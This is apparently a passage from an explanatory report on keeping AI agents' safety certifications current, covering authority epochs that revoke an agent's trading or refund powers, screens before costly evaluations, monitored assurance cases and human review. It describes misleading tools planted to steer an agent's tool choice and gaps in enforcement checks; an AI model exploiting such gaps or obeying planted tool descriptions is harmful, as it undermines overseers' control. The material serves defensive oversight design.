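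ACCA uses a dependency graph to find the consequences. In this case, the graph links the assumption about price swings to the test report, the report to the claim that the strategy is safe, and that claim to the permission to trade. The graph resembles the record of what each proof depends on, but ACCA uses it to change the agent's powers rather than to list proofs to rerun. The company's policy determines which powers remain, and they can never exceed a limit set by the person responsible.

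ACCA increases a version number, called the authority epoch, whenever the agent's powers change, and it records the current epoch in each approval it issues. In Shajari's example, the agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. An enforcement point compares the approval's epoch with the current one and refuses the order, so the agent has to apply again under epoch 42. A system that withdrew approvals only after policy edits would have let the order through, because nobody edited the policy.

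The prototype keeps a single epoch number for all of an agent's powers, so it would also refuse a waiting order that the new limit allows. By contrast, formation-consistent dispatch, the method for calls that wait while a server changes, can let a waiting call proceed if the replacement server is safe for it. ACCA also leaves a short gap if the enforcement point checks the epoch number just before contacting an outside broker, because the number can change before the broker accepts the order. Closing that gap requires the broker's cooperation.

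Shajari tested ACCA only with one set of trading rules and a simulated broker:

- When the market moved into unfamiliar conditions, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000. It lost permission to trade real money and could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. Its powers returned when the market did.
- With the same evidence and a more risk-tolerant policy, the agent kept permission to trade real money, up to $5,000 an order.
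- A change to a dashboard's colour theme affected neither the agent's powers nor the epoch.
- The gateway refused an approval from an earlier epoch before it reached the simulated broker. The test presented the old approval directly, so it did not exercise the queue.

The tests show that the program follows the dependencies Shajari gave it, but they don't show that a company could list the right ones for its own agent. ACCA also can't respond to a change until a monitor or a person detects it. If the payment provider switched to cents, the epoch would stay the same until then.

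### A cheap screen before a full evaluation

Some evaluations are too expensive to repeat after every change. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, studied agents that choose from hundreds of tools, many published by strangers. A search program shortlists ten tools for the user's request, and a model picks one. A small Llama model picked a suitable tool 77% of the time with the original collection. The researchers then added misleading tools over ten rounds, adapting them to the model's choices. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model would choose suitable tools in all ten rounds at most 20% of the time.

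That result holds for one collection of tools, and a full run took about three and a half hours on four data-centre processors. Yeon and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage audit. The first stage runs only the search program, on a fixed set of requests, before and after an update. It measures how often a suitable tool drops off the shortlist, and how much the old shortlist *A* differs from the new one *B*:

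1 − |*A* ∩ *B*|/|*A* ∪ *B*|

If an update replaces one tool out of ten, the old and new lists share nine tools and contain eleven different tools in total, so the difference is 1 − 9/11, or 0.18. The company runs the full evaluation only if the difference exceeds its threshold.

The researchers neither tested this audit nor suggested a threshold, but one of their results supports the idea. When they added 1,000 ordinary tools to a collection of 300, the upper limit on the success rate fell only from 19% to 17%, so a large update may not need a full evaluation.

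A screen that checks only the shortlist can miss changes in which tool the model chooses. In the same study, the upper limit was only 43% even when a suitable tool was always on the shortlist, because the model often preferred a misleading one. If a publisher adds the word "official" to the description of a tool already on the shortlist, the model might start choosing that tool, but the shortlist could stay the same and the update would pass the screen. A company should therefore include a small sample of the model's actual choices in the first stage. As with updates under a PCCP, it should also compare each new version with the one it last evaluated in full, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

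The retailer could use a screen to decide when to repeat its 5,000 simulated conversations. It doesn't need one for its Cedar proofs, which take seconds.

### Updating a safety case from monitoring data

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to keep this kind of evidence current. They write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a safety case traditionally stays largely settled until the next design change or certification. This approach no longer works when another company can change the model without notice.

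*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching monitors to the claims in an assurance case. The system would reopen a claim when a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or when confidence in the claim falls below a set level, such as 0.95. After a change, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then produce new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones in an order based on cost and importance to safety. The monitors are still a design. So far the researchers have built only the part used before deployment, which rewrites the argument when the results from one of their two verification tools change.

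A confidence score needs a rule for how far to fall after a failure. Let *m* be the number of checks that passed and *f* the number that failed. A standard way to calculate belief in a claim is

*m*/(*m* + *f* + 2)

Suppose the retailer has matched 200 refunds with its bank records and found no errors. Its confidence that the tool pays the right amount is 200/202, or 0.990. One wrong refund would lower this only to 0.985, and it would take nine to lower it below 0.95.

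*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay with a rule under which confidence grows gradually while checks pass but drops immediately when one fails. The rule deliberately departs from standard statistical updating to respond faster. The paper's example is a driving program that detects traffic cones and will inevitably miss some. A confidence score suits claims like this, where some failures are expected, and it would suit the share of conversations in which the retailer's model follows its instructions. It does not suit the assumption that the refund tool counts in dollars. A single refund paid in cents disproves that assumption, so the retailer should void the certificate immediately.

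### What the agent may do in the meantime

Once a trigger has voided a certificate, the organisation can stop the agent, reduce its powers or have people approve its actions until it is recertified. Levy and Berger would match the response to the agent's importance. If a minor agent fails a check, its owner is notified and nothing more happens. If a department relies on the agent, the failure is reported to an administrator, and the agent's use may be restricted until it passes again.

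Stopping the agent is the safest way to enforce the $500 limit, but it is also the most disruptive option for customers. If a certificate lasts about a month on average and a new one takes three days, the agent is out of use about 9% of the time. The retailer needs enough staff to issue refunds by hand on those days.

Reducing the agent's powers lets some of the work continue, but the remaining powers must not depend on the assumption now in doubt. Suppose the other retailer, whose tool counted in cents and had a limit of 50,000, suspects that something about the amounts has changed. Cutting the limit to 5,000 may not be enough, because if the tool now counts in dollars, the agent could still refund almost $5,000. It would be safer to let the agent look up orders and draft refunds, and have staff make the payments another way. ACCA follows the same principle by removing any power that depends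 on an unsupported claim, unless the company's policy explicitly allows the agent to keep it.

Human approval helps only if the reviewer has information that the agent lacks. A manager who sees a request to refund "450" can't tell whether the tool will pay $450 or $4.50, but could tell from the result of a fresh test refund. The manager also has to read the requests, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests checking this by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests occasionally planting a wrong but harmless proposal to see whether reviewers notice, with software that blocks the proposal if they miss it.

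Whichever option the retailer chooses, the restriction should also cover calls that are already approved and waiting to run. A version number like the authority epoch is useful for this. The retailer should choose before any trigger occurs, because a team with a queue of customers will be tempted to leave the agent running.

### Calling a change minor

Strict triggers give organisations a reason to describe changes as minor. If a voided certificate takes the agent offline for three days, the team that runs it will tend to conclude that changes have "no effect" and don't void the certificate. EU providers have a similar incentive when they decide whether a change is a substantial modification.

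The profile proposal acknowledges that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. It would base classifications on evidence and disregard unsupported claims, and it leaves pilot projects to show whether that is enough. Both worked examples end the profile after any "material change", but the draft doesn't define "material", so organisations have some room to argue that a change doesn't count. None of these proposals includes data on how often organisations play down changes, so the size of the problem is unknown.

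Making retests quicker is a better remedy than loosening the triggers, which would remove the temptation only by permitting what the team would otherwise do quietly. If a partial retest takes an hour, the team gains little by claiming that a change has no effect. The retailer can also write the sorting rules before a change arrives and let software apply them where possible, as with schema comparisons. If the evidence doesn't show whether a change has an effect, the change should trigger a retest. Levy and Berger's prototype auditor similarly reports "unknown" instead of a pass when evidence is missing. Someone outside the team can then check a sample of the changes marked as having no effect.

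Dates and measured breaches are useful triggers because they don't depend on how anyone has labelled a change. A footnote in the profile proposal suggests revoking every profile after a fixed number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it using fresh information. Expiry limits how long a wrong label can do harm, and the agent loses its approval if the team does nothing. Reasserting a profile could become a formality, so each renewal should require new test results.
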